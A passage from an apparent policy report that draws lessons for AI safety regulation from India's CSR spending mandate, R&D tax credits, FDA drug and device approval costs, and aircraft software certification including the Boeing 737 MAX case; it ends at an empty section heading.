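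AI companies would probably find relabeling easier than these manufacturers did, because a single experiment can serve both safety and capabilities. To detect relabeling the way Chen and colleagues did, auditors would need detailed figures for the other categories too. If safety compute rose by five points just as model testing fell by five, auditors would know to check whether testing had been relabeled as safety. That is a good reason to require disclosures for a year or two before setting a floor, since companies would have an incentive to relabel once the floor was in force.

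### A minimum for social spending in India

Under India's Companies Act of 2013, larger companies must spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes, such as education, health or the environment, or explain why they spent less. A company that does neither faces a small fine. The rule applies to any company with a yearly profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), and to others with sales or net worth above a set threshold.

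*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared companies that the rule covered with companies it didn't. The rule raised the probability that a company spent anything on social causes by about 33 percentage points. Average spending rose by 6 million rupees per company, about 9% of the previous year's average among companies that reported such spending. Most companies didn't have to disclose these figures before the rule took effect, so Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero. Among only the companies that reported a figure, the increase was about 15%.

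The data are better for India's 100 largest companies, which had to disclose their spending a year earlier than the rest. Those that had spent less than 2% increased their spending, while those that had spent more cut back toward the minimum. The increases were larger than the cuts, so total spending rose. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether companies with unusually high spending were just returning to normal, but this didn't seem to explain the cuts.

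In the simple model of a safety budget, a minimum below what a company already spends has no effect. The Indian companies may have behaved differently because they had been spending partly to improve their reputations. One executive quoted by Columbia Business School said charitable giving had been good for the company's reputation, but "now it's just about legal compliance." If customers and officials treat the legal minimum as enough, a company gets less credit for doing more. Another executive said boards now discussed whether an activity counted toward the 2%.

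The same thing could happen with AI safety, which companies also use to attract staff and customers. Suppose three companies of equal size put 2%, 4% and 9% of their compute into safety, and a law requires at least 5%. If all three move to 5%, the first two add four points between them and the company that spent the most cuts four, so the industry's total doesn't change. With so few leading AI companies, a single large cut could cancel everyone else's increases, whereas in India a large cut was one change among many.

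A company that spends on safety mainly because it fears an accident would have less reason to cut back, since a required minimum wouldn't reduce its losses from an accident. A legislature could also forbid companies to reduce the share they already spend on safety. But a company that expected such a rule might keep its safety spending low beforehand.

The share of companies that advertised also fell among those covered by the Indian rule, which suggests that some replaced advertising with social spending that served a similar purpose. The evidence for this is weaker among smaller companies. An AI company could likewise meet a safety spending minimum by moving money from work that makes its products more reliable but doesn't count as safety.

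### Tax credits and government contracts

Arbel proposes rewarding companies for safety work instead of requiring it, partly because US politicians are reluctant to pass mandates. A tax credit would refund part of what a company spends on safety research. The model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that these companies already had plenty of money, so the credit mattered because it changed where they spent the next dollar.

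The invented company with $2 billion to lose shows how strong the effect might be. Without a credit, it spends $69 million on safety and accepts a 5% risk of an accident. A 20% credit means that each dollar of safety costs it only 80 cents, so it keeps spending until another dollar saves it 80 cents:

2 · exp(−s/100) = 0.8

This gives about $92 million in safety spending and a 4% risk. The government pays $18 million, and safety spending rises by slightly more than that. Cutting the risk to 1% would take an 80% credit, which would cost the government $184 million and add $161 million in safety spending. Much of the government's money would pay for safety work the company would have done anyway.

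The credit also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. If the company in the example relabeled another $69 million this way, a 20% credit would bring it about $14 million for no additional safety work. Arbel considers the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research the most serious objection to the credit, and relies on outside certification and audits to address it. He also argues that companies already invest as much as they want in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense.

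That reply covers only companies that would use the subsidy to do more capability research. Other companies could keep their spending the same and relabel it on the tax form, as many Chinese firms seem to have done.

Chen and colleagues found that a plain tax credit was the cheaper way to encourage research when firms had little reason to relabel other spending as research. When relabeling was common, a threshold could work better, because fewer firms claimed the reward and inspectors could concentrate on them. This advantage would be smaller in AI, because a credit limited to the leading companies would leave inspectors with only a few to watch even without a threshold. A threshold would also bring back the problem seen in India, since a company gains nothing from spending more than the threshold requires.

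The other rewards Arbel proposes depend less on what a company spends. Buyers could get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI services with a safety certificate, and certified companies could get priority for government contracts. A company couldn't earn a certificate by renaming a budget line, but it could concentrate on whatever the certificate measured. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability. A certificate based on such tests would mostly reward companies for building more capable models.

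A government could also wait to offer rewards until the danger was greater. IFP, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the risk from AI systems that do AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety or to serving more users. This would avoid paying for safety work that nobody needs yet, but the methods for measuring the risk would have to be ready before a company reached the threshold.

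Instead of subsidizing safety research, a government could tax capability research. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a progressive tax on the compute a company uses for its own research with a hard cap. If the tax covers all research, nobody has to separate safety research from capability research, but safety research becomes more expensive too. If the law exempts safety research, companies can save money by labeling other research "safety," and the tax office has to tell the two apart, which the AI Futures Project hoped publication would make unnecessary.

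## What drug approval did to pharmaceutical research budgets

Since 1938, drug companies in the United States have not been allowed to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence for it. Producing that evidence now accounts for at least half the cost of developing a drug. Economists have studied the effects of this requirement for decades, so it offers much better data than anything available for AI.

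### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and on animals, which takes about two and a half years. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. The FDA can stop these human trials or order changes to them. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed*, describe the three usual phases:

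- In phase 1, up to about 100 healthy volunteers take different doses, so that researchers can see which doses are safe and tolerable.
- In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it works.
- In phase 3, as many as several thousand patients take the dose that seems best. This phase can last from one to four years and should confirm the earlier results.

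The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. The review takes 16 months on average (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016, *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*), and the path from the first human test to approval takes about eight years. About 12% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. Some testing continues after approval, either because the FDA requires it or because the company wants to sell the drug for another use.

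### The laws of 1938 and 1962

The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA didn't object within a fixed period of at most 180 days, the company could start selling the drug.

The 1962 amendments grew out of Senate hearings on companies that sold new drugs of doubtful value at high prices. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that the amendments would have passed without thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experiments.

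Since 1962, companies have also had to show that a drug has the effects they claim for it. The amendments that added this requirement gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the deadline for its decisions. The average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978).

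A law that required AI companies to show that their models were safe would resemble the 1938 law more than the 1962 amendments, because it wouldn't require proof that the models were useful. Most of the economic evidence concerns the 1962 amendments, so it may overstate the cost of a safety requirement alone. In 1959, two decades after the 1938 law, companies introduced 63 drugs with new active ingredients, the most in any year since World War II. Companies could evidently innovate rapidly under a safety requirement with a deadline.

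### Where the money goes

DiMasi and colleagues collected confidential figures from ten companies on 106 drugs that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. The table shows the average cost per approved drug, in millions of 2013 dollars.

| | Before human trials | Human trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | 430 (31%) | 965 (69%) | 1,395 |
| Including the cost of capital | 1,098 (43%) | 1,460 (57%) | 2,558 |

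The cost of capital is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for the drug to go on sale. DiMasi and colleagues set it at 10.5% a year, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71.

Most of the money for human trials goes to drugs that fail. Testing a drug through all three phases costs about $339 million. The average drug that enters trials costs only $114 million to test, because most drop out before phase 3, the most expensive phase. Fewer than one in eight succeeds, so a company pays for trials of about eight and a half drugs, a total of $965 million, for each one it can sell.

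Wouters and colleagues used public financial reports, which had data on 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. In their corrected version of September 2022, the average cost of developing a drug is $1,559 million and the median is $1,142 million, both in 2018 dollars and including failures and the cost of capital. DiMasi and colleagues' average is about $2,800 million in the same dollars.

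The biggest reason for the gap seems to be the cost of work done before human trials. DiMasi and colleagues put this at 43% of the total. Wouters and colleagues could see these costs directly for only 19 drugs, with a median share of 9.6%. That figure may be too low, because companies often don't assign early laboratory work to a particular drug. When Wouters and colleagues applied the 43% share to every drug in their sample, their average rose to $2,601 million.

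They also assumed a higher success rate, with 13.8% of drugs that enter trials winning approval. Using an older estimate of 10.4% would raise their average to $1,977 million. Their sample contains many smaller companies, which may run cheaper trials, while most of DiMasi and colleagues' ten companies were large.

Outsiders can't check the confidential data, and drug companies help fund the research center at Tufts University where DiMasi works. Love's critical briefing, *The Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* (2016), described the trial costs as the only real data in DiMasi's paper. Outsiders can check the public reports, but these probably leave out some early research.

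Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated much lower average costs in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*. Their figures were $173 million per drug excluding failures, $516 million including failures, and $879 million including both failures and the cost of capital. A quoted cost of developing a drug can therefore fall almost anywhere between $173 million and $2.8 billion.

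The studies agree more closely on how companies divide the money. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed the literature and found that human trials make up 50% to 58% of the total. This share isn't directly comparable to the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety. Drug trials test whether a drug works and whether it causes harm in the same experiment, so nobody can say how much of their cost is safety spending. AI companies also run many tests of how well their models work, but they don't count those as safety.

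### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman tried to work out how many drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. In this model, the industry wants to have a certain number of drugs available, N*, which depends on recent sales of prescriptions and recent spending on doctors. Each year, companies close part of the gap between N* and N, the number they have already introduced:

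new drugs = k · (N* − N)

Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated that k was about two thirds. With the actual figures for prescriptions and doctors after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year. Companies introduced 25 fewer a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, he estimated that their net loss equaled a 5% to 10% tax on drugs. This estimate leaves out any effect on drug safety.

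The 60% estimate depends heavily on the predicted recovery in new drugs. The number introduced each year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model, which he fitted to only 15 years of data, treats this fall as temporary. If companies would otherwise have continued to introduce 27 a year, the amendments reduced the number by about 40%.

FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. But Grabowski and colleagues pointed out that most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline. Peltzman's data from hospitals and other experts suggested that, both before and after 1962, less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. The amendments therefore don't seem to have mainly removed ineffective drugs.

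Grabowski and colleagues raised a different objection, that Peltzman's method counted every change left out of his model as an effect of the amendments. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, scientists might already have found the easiest drugs, and better science had made safety tests more elaborate. All three would also have affected Britain, which didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971, so Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new drugs the American and British industries discovered per dollar of research. In the table, each country's figure for 1966–70 is set at 100.

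| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new American drug. Grabowski and colleagues estimated in more detail that the amendments raised this cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. The number of new drugs per research dollar in Britain then fell steeply in the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own rules.

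The comparison has only two years of British data from before 1962. Its estimate should also be too low, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules. The comparison is still much better evidence than Peltzman's because it allows for changes that affected both countries.

### Did total research spending rise?

Research spending by American drug companies grew severalfold during this period, even as the number of new drugs fell. But sales of medicines were growing too, so the increase doesn't show that the amendments raised total spending.

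A rough calculation suggests that the amendments may even have lowered total research spending. If they cut the number of new drugs from 41 to 16 a year, as Peltzman thought, and multiplied the research cost of each by between 1.8 and 2.3, total spending would have been 10% to 30% lower than without them. If they cut the number of drugs by only 40%, total spending would have been 8% to 38% higher. Nobody can tell from these studies which is right. In both cases, companies spent far more on each drug they introduced.

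A release condition for AI could have the same effect, as in the earlier example of a company that drops some releases under a 1% risk limit.

A high cost per drug should also lead companies to drop drugs that few people would buy. Average yearly sales of a new drug in its first three years rose from $1.7 million for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71, not adjusted for inflation. This increase fits the theory, but Peltzman found no strong evidence that companies were selling more of each new drug than before.

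### How much testing would companies do anyway?

Even without the FDA, a drug company would test its products to avoid lawsuits and convince doctors, and because an insurer might refuse to pay for a drug without evidence. No study seems to have measured how much of their current trial spending companies would keep for these reasons alone.

The comparison with Britain suggests that the 1962 amendments multiplied the research cost of a new drug by roughly 1.8 to 2.3. If so, companies would have spent 43% to 56% as much per drug without them. But this estimate includes laboratory work and the safety tests that the 1938 law already required, so the voluntary share of spending on human trials could be quite different.

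Grabowski and colleagues cite an Eli Lilly executive who argued that drug companies would have adopted many of the more advanced safety tests in their own interest. Doctors and public health systems can also demand evidence. Before 1963, a British committee reviewed drugs after they went on sale, and the National Health Service could discourage doctors from prescribing those of "unproven value."

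The testimony behind the 1962 amendments suggests that this kind of pressure was weak in America. A former medical director of a drug company told the Senate that companies sold many of their failures, and that good promotion could make a poor drug look impressive long enough to be profitable.

Stents, the small tubes used to open blocked arteries, offer a more recent comparison. Until recently, European regulators often approved a stent after laboratory tests or a small trial with no control group, while the FDA required a large randomized trial, as Grennan and Town explain on an LSE blog. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) found signs that doctors learned something valuable from the additional American testing. This suggests that doctors and insurers had not demanded equally good evidence in Europe, since companies would then have had to run large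 trials there anyway.

They also estimated what the testing was worth. More testing gives doctors better information, but it delays new products and makes them more expensive to introduce. In their model, the American requirements were close to the best level, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Peltzman, by contrast, found that the 1962 amendments left patients worse off overall. Both results could be right, since testing requirements could suit stents in the 2000s and still have been too strict for drugs in the 1960s.

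### Which diseases companies study

Approval also affects which drugs companies try to develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. A company usually has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. This takes a few years for advanced cancer, but it can take more than a decade for early cancer because most patients survive that long anyway.

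Testing a drug uses up part of its patent. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for it when they discover a drug, not when they start selling it. One trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread took three years, and a private company paid for it. Another trial, in men with early prostate cancer, took 18 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for it. A company that had patented its drug at the start of the longer trial would have had only two years of protection left at the end.

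The same pattern holds in the overall numbers. Budish and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to other parts of the body and just over 6,000 for those that hadn't. Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

Companies might avoid early cancers because the science is harder or because fewer patients want the drugs. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukemia and lymphoma, where researchers can judge drugs by counting blood cells instead of waiting for patients to die. The blood cell count is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the result doctors care about. They found no shortage of research on these cancers in patients who were likely to live longer.

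The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) shows that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers. For other cancers, the gains were concentrated among the deadliest types.

Publicly funded researchers were also less reluctant than companies to run long trials. All six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of delays in bringing drugs to market.

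The study can't separate the effect of patents from that of managers who care too much about quick profits. Starting patents later would help only with the patent problem, while accepting more surrogate endpoints would help with both, provided those endpoints predict whether patients live longer.

### Being first with a new device

The FDA also approves medical devices, and it costs more to be the first company with a new kind of device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company waited about 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval than the next. By Stern's rough estimate, the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. According to an account by the Smith School of Business, the delay equals 16% to 21% of the time the first company could expect to have the market to itself.

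The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was. It seems to have come partly from uncertainty about what the FDA would ask for. Stern suggests the agency could reduce that uncertainty by publishing timely guidance and communicating better. Small companies were less likely to be first, probably because they were least able to withstand the delay.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of device but not others. Companies developed more and better devices of the types with looser rules, and small companies and those with little experience of regulation increased their innovation most. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600% when the FDA moved a type of device into a less strictly regulated class, and by 72% when it deregulated other types more fully.

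Strict approval therefore favors large companies that know the regulator well and discourages companies from being first. In medicine, that usually means patients wait longer for useful drugs. In AI, the first model with a new ability may also be the most dangerous, so a rule that made companies less eager to be first could have a benefit it doesn't have in medicine. But it would also delay useful models and could leave the industry with fewer competitors.

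### An FDA for AI

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose Nobel Prize-winning work led to modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Companies would have to convince a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it. Hinton said satisfying the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and AI needs at least this kind of requirement (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

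A billion dollars is close to DiMasi and colleagues' figure for human trials, but that figure includes the drugs that fail. The $339 million for one drug that goes through all three phases is a better comparison for a single model. Even that would be more than the Chinese company MiniMax spent on everything in the first nine months of 2025. AI tests might cost much less, since a company doesn't have to follow thousands of patients for years. But AI companies release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

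*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval of the most advanced AI models after the government puts several other measures in place. Carpenter and Ezell were more skeptical in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought simply copying drug approval would suit these models poorly. The product is hard to define, many companies may have a hand in it, and nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate how likely they are. Harm from a model could also spread well beyond the people who use it.

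Drug approval depends on at least three things that make the system workable, and AI has them only in part.

**Protection from competitors.** A drug company can spend a decade on tests because its patent then keeps rivals from selling the same drug. If a company patented a drug on the day it was first made and development took the average time, it would have a little over nine years of protection left after approval. European law restores some of the lost time for medicines but not for medical devices, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. That review describes a 2026 economic model in which three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%.

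AI companies have no comparable period without competition. If a better model will replace a new one after a year, a three-month review takes up a quarter of its commercial life. But they may need this protection less. Once a drug's patent expires, another company can sell a copy without repeating the trials. A company that trains its own AI model would have to test that model too, so it couldn't avoid the cost by waiting for a rival to pay.

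A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, whereas AI companies frequently update their models and connect them to new tools, and customers adapt them further. A regulator could require a new review after every important change, but companies might then delay changes that would make a model safer. The regulator could also approve a model only for certain uses, as it does with drugs. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Each of these devices has a defined medical purpose, while people use a general model for almost anything.

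Drug companies and the FDA usually agree in advance on a trial's endpoints, the outcomes it will measure, such as how long patients live. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that AI has no common scale for deciding when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed safeguards for each level of danger. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that the most advanced models have exposed the limits of current tests.

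More money for testing wouldn't completely solve this problem. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies from it, researchers can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than about one patient in 1,000. The hypothetical AI company that had to limit the risk of a serious accident to 1% per model would need about 300 similar releases without an accident to show this by the same method. Regulators couldn't wait for that, so they would have to rely on surrogate endpoints, such as whether a model helps testers plan an attack.

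Researchers can compare blood cancer patients' blood counts with how long the patients live, but nobody has enough data on AI disasters to check in the same way whether a safety test predicts them. The experience with cancer drugs also suggests that AI companies would concentrate their spending on harms that have quick, accepted tests, and might neglect those that take years to appear, such as a gradual loss of human control over AI systems.

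Some people in government and industry prefer a different model. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said they might soon agree on a regulator similar to FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund to supervise themselves under government oversight. Such a body might update its tests faster than a government agency, but the companies would have more influence over what counted as passing.

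Any of these regulators would need to decide on its tests early. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have government agencies publish hazard levels, and the safeguards for each, within six months. Stern's advice about timely guidance suggests publishing these before an approval requirement takes effect. Otherwise, the first companies to apply could wait months for the regulator to decide what to require, without their models becoming any safer.

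## What aircraft certification did to engineering budgets

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, a government's approval of the design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one after the manufacturer shows, through calculations, ground tests and test flights, that the design meets the safety rules. Aviation regulators also check how engineers designed and tested the aircraft, whereas drug regulators mostly judge a product by its effects on patients. Certification therefore affects a manufacturer's budget years before the first flight.

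### The one-in-a-billion limit

The FAA limits how likely each failure may be, depending on the harm it would do. The limits below are from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to the main rule on aircraft systems.

| Type of failure | Typical harm | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
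| Major | Distress or injuries, and much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last limit goes back to British standards for the Concorde, a supersonic airliner of the 1960s. Severe accidents then happened about once in a million flight hours, and British regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

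1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The limit therefore depends on very rough estimates. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. If an aircraft model flies 100 million hours in total, a failure that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of ever happening.

No test program could confirm such a low rate. A manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to confirm it by the method researchers use for rare drug deaths. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that much. Engineers instead calculate the rate from what they know about the parts.

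Suppose a control system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours on average. If they fail independently and the crew checks both before every one-hour flight, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit of 1 in 1 billion. But if the backup can fail without anyone noticing and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken 0.5% of the time on average. The chance of losing both then rises to 1 in 20 million, 50 times the limit. The manufacturer could fix this by having mechanics test the backup every 20 hours or by installing a monitor that reports the fault at once, which is the option the FAA prefers.

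The FAA also rejects almost any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This forces manufacturers to pay for duplicate sensors, computers and hydraulic lines even where one very reliable part would meet the numerical limit. The FAA treats a calculated probability as only part of the evidence, and it won't accept a calculation that a failure is nearly impossible if experience shows that it can happen.

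### Why software needs a different rule

This method works for parts that break at random, such as pumps and circuits. Software fails because of mistakes in its design or code, which have the same effect whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers can't look up a failure rate for a mistake they haven't found. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, so it lets manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard for how to develop the software.

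The one-in-a-billion limit is an outcome standard, whereas DO-178C is a process requirement with five levels, A to E. Engineers analyze what could go wrong with the whole aircraft, then give each subsystem a level that matches the worst harm it could contribute to, as LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* explains. Software that moves the tail may be Level A, while the passengers' film menu is Level E.

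The testing requirements in the table below are from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). The last column is a productivity estimate from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, based on industry experience with the previous version of the standard.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly tests must cover the code | Lines of code per developer per day |
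|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition in a decision | 3–12 |
| B | Hazardous | Each outcome of a decision | 8–20 |
| C | Major | Each statement | 15–40 |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement | 25–64 |
| E | None | No coverage requirement | No estimate |

For example, a program might allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are turning or the pilot has overridden a lock. Level C needs only one test, which runs the statement that allows reverse thrust. Level B needs a second test in which the program blocks reverse thrust. Level A needs at least four tests, because engineers have to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, Level A needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

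The standard also requires traceability, which means engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must be able to trace the code back to a requirement. This exposes missing functions and code that nobody asked for. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer has to do much of the checking. Of the 71 objectives that Level A software must meet, 43 concern verification.

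### What the highest level costs

Eurocontrol estimates that a line of Level A code takes about five to eight times as much work as a line of Level D code. A Brazilian aerospace company's records fit the estimate for Level A. Its flight-control program had about 170,000 lines and took about 270,000 working hours, or roughly five lines per developer per day. The team had 45 people during coding and 55 during verification.

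Dollar figures are less reliable. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-checking tool, puts the cost of certifying a complex Level A system at more than $25 million and the cost per line at about $100. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* attributes a similar cost per line to a company that sells certified software. The Brazilian project took 1.6 hours per line, so $100 a line would mean about $63 an hour, which is plausible but may be low for American engineers.

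These figures don't show how much of the work is due to the rule. Flight-control software is harder to write than a film menu, and manufacturers would test it carefully even without the rule. The consultancy AFuzion says the previous version of the standard raised initial development costs by 20% to 40%. If so, a system that costs $25 million under the standard would have cost $18 million to $21 million without it. But AFuzion helps companies with certification, so it has a reason to make certification look affordable. Good teams reportedly write up to 16 lines a day of other highly reliable software, on which no lives depend. That rate is within the Level B range, which also suggests that companies would do much of this work anyway.

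The evidence shows that certification makes critical software more expensive. But Boeing and Airbus don't publish certification's share of an aircraft's development budget, so the evidence doesn't show whether the money comes from research on better aircraft, profits or higher prices.

### Where the rules steer the money

A process requirement makes companies pay for the specified work even when engineers see little value in it. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates that low-level tests take an average of two days per function, and reports a general view that they have relatively low value. At that rate, low-level testing of a program with 1,000 functions would take one engineer about nine years.

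This expense gave companies a reason to invest in better methods. Airbus replaced such tests with mathematical proofs that the code meets its requirements, starting with the A400M, A380 and A350. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys in which proofs typically saved 30% to 50%, although Airbus has published no figures. Dassault saved about a month of one person's work on each software release.

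Companies could do this because regulators allow substitutes. A supplement to DO-178C accepts proofs in place of some tests, and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, lets companies propose another method if it is equally safe. A similar clause in an AI law could encourage companies to develop better and cheaper safety tests.

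Certification also favors familiar designs. If the rules don't cover a new feature, the FAA has to write "special conditions" for it, which takes more time and money. In 2024 the agency added some of these conditions to its general rules, according to the aviation news service AIN (2024).

Certification is less demanding for modified aircraft than for new designs. For a small change, a manufacturer may only have to explain why its earlier safety assessment still applies. It can also ask for exceptions where meeting a newer rule would be impractical. This avoids unnecessary work when a change really is small, but it gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying an old design when they might otherwise develop a new one.

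### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the thirteenth model of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing developed it under heavy pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million on 200 aircraft, if regulators required such training. When an engineer suggested a computer-based check on the airspeed readings, managers rejected the idea because of the cost and the risk that it would make simulator training necessary.

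The 737 MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The software relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact."

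Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct any malfunction. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten and described the result as "catastrophic." In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about this change agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

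On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. A similar failure on March 10, 2019 killed all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

Part of the problem was that Boeing's own employees did some of the checking. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf because they know the design well and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt "undue pressure," and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. The committee documented four cases in which such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, including one in which an employee agreed with the plan to play down MCAS. Not all four cases involved breaking FAA rules.

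Delegation isn't unusual in aviation. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that accredited outsiders can also evaluate software under the authority's oversight. An AI regulator with few experts would probably have to delegate too, and it would need to protect the evaluators from pressure by whoever pays them.

The case also shows how certification can fail to protect a safety budget. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the program's retesting of flight electronics after changes. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours of simulator work. At $100 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost $1.3 million. The crashes and the 20-month grounding that followed cost Boeing roughly $20 billion by most estimates. The testing Boeing cut might not have caught the fault, but a company with that much to lose had a strong financial reason to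 look harder. Boeing seems to have misjudged the risk, like the overconfident AI developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had followed the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the employees who do the checks. It also required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information.

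Writing the detailed rules took years. The FAA did not propose rules on disclosure until January 2024, in the Federal Register's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). That April, the FAA's final rule *Safety Management Systems* (2024) required aircraft manufacturers to have a formal system for finding and managing risks. In August, the agency's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardized how manufacturers assess the systems of large aircraft. In the accompanying guide, manufacturers are instructed to document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to failures.

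An AI law would also have to define when a modified product counts as new. If updates to an approved model got a lighter review, companies would have a reason to present new models as updates.

### Looser rules for small aircraft

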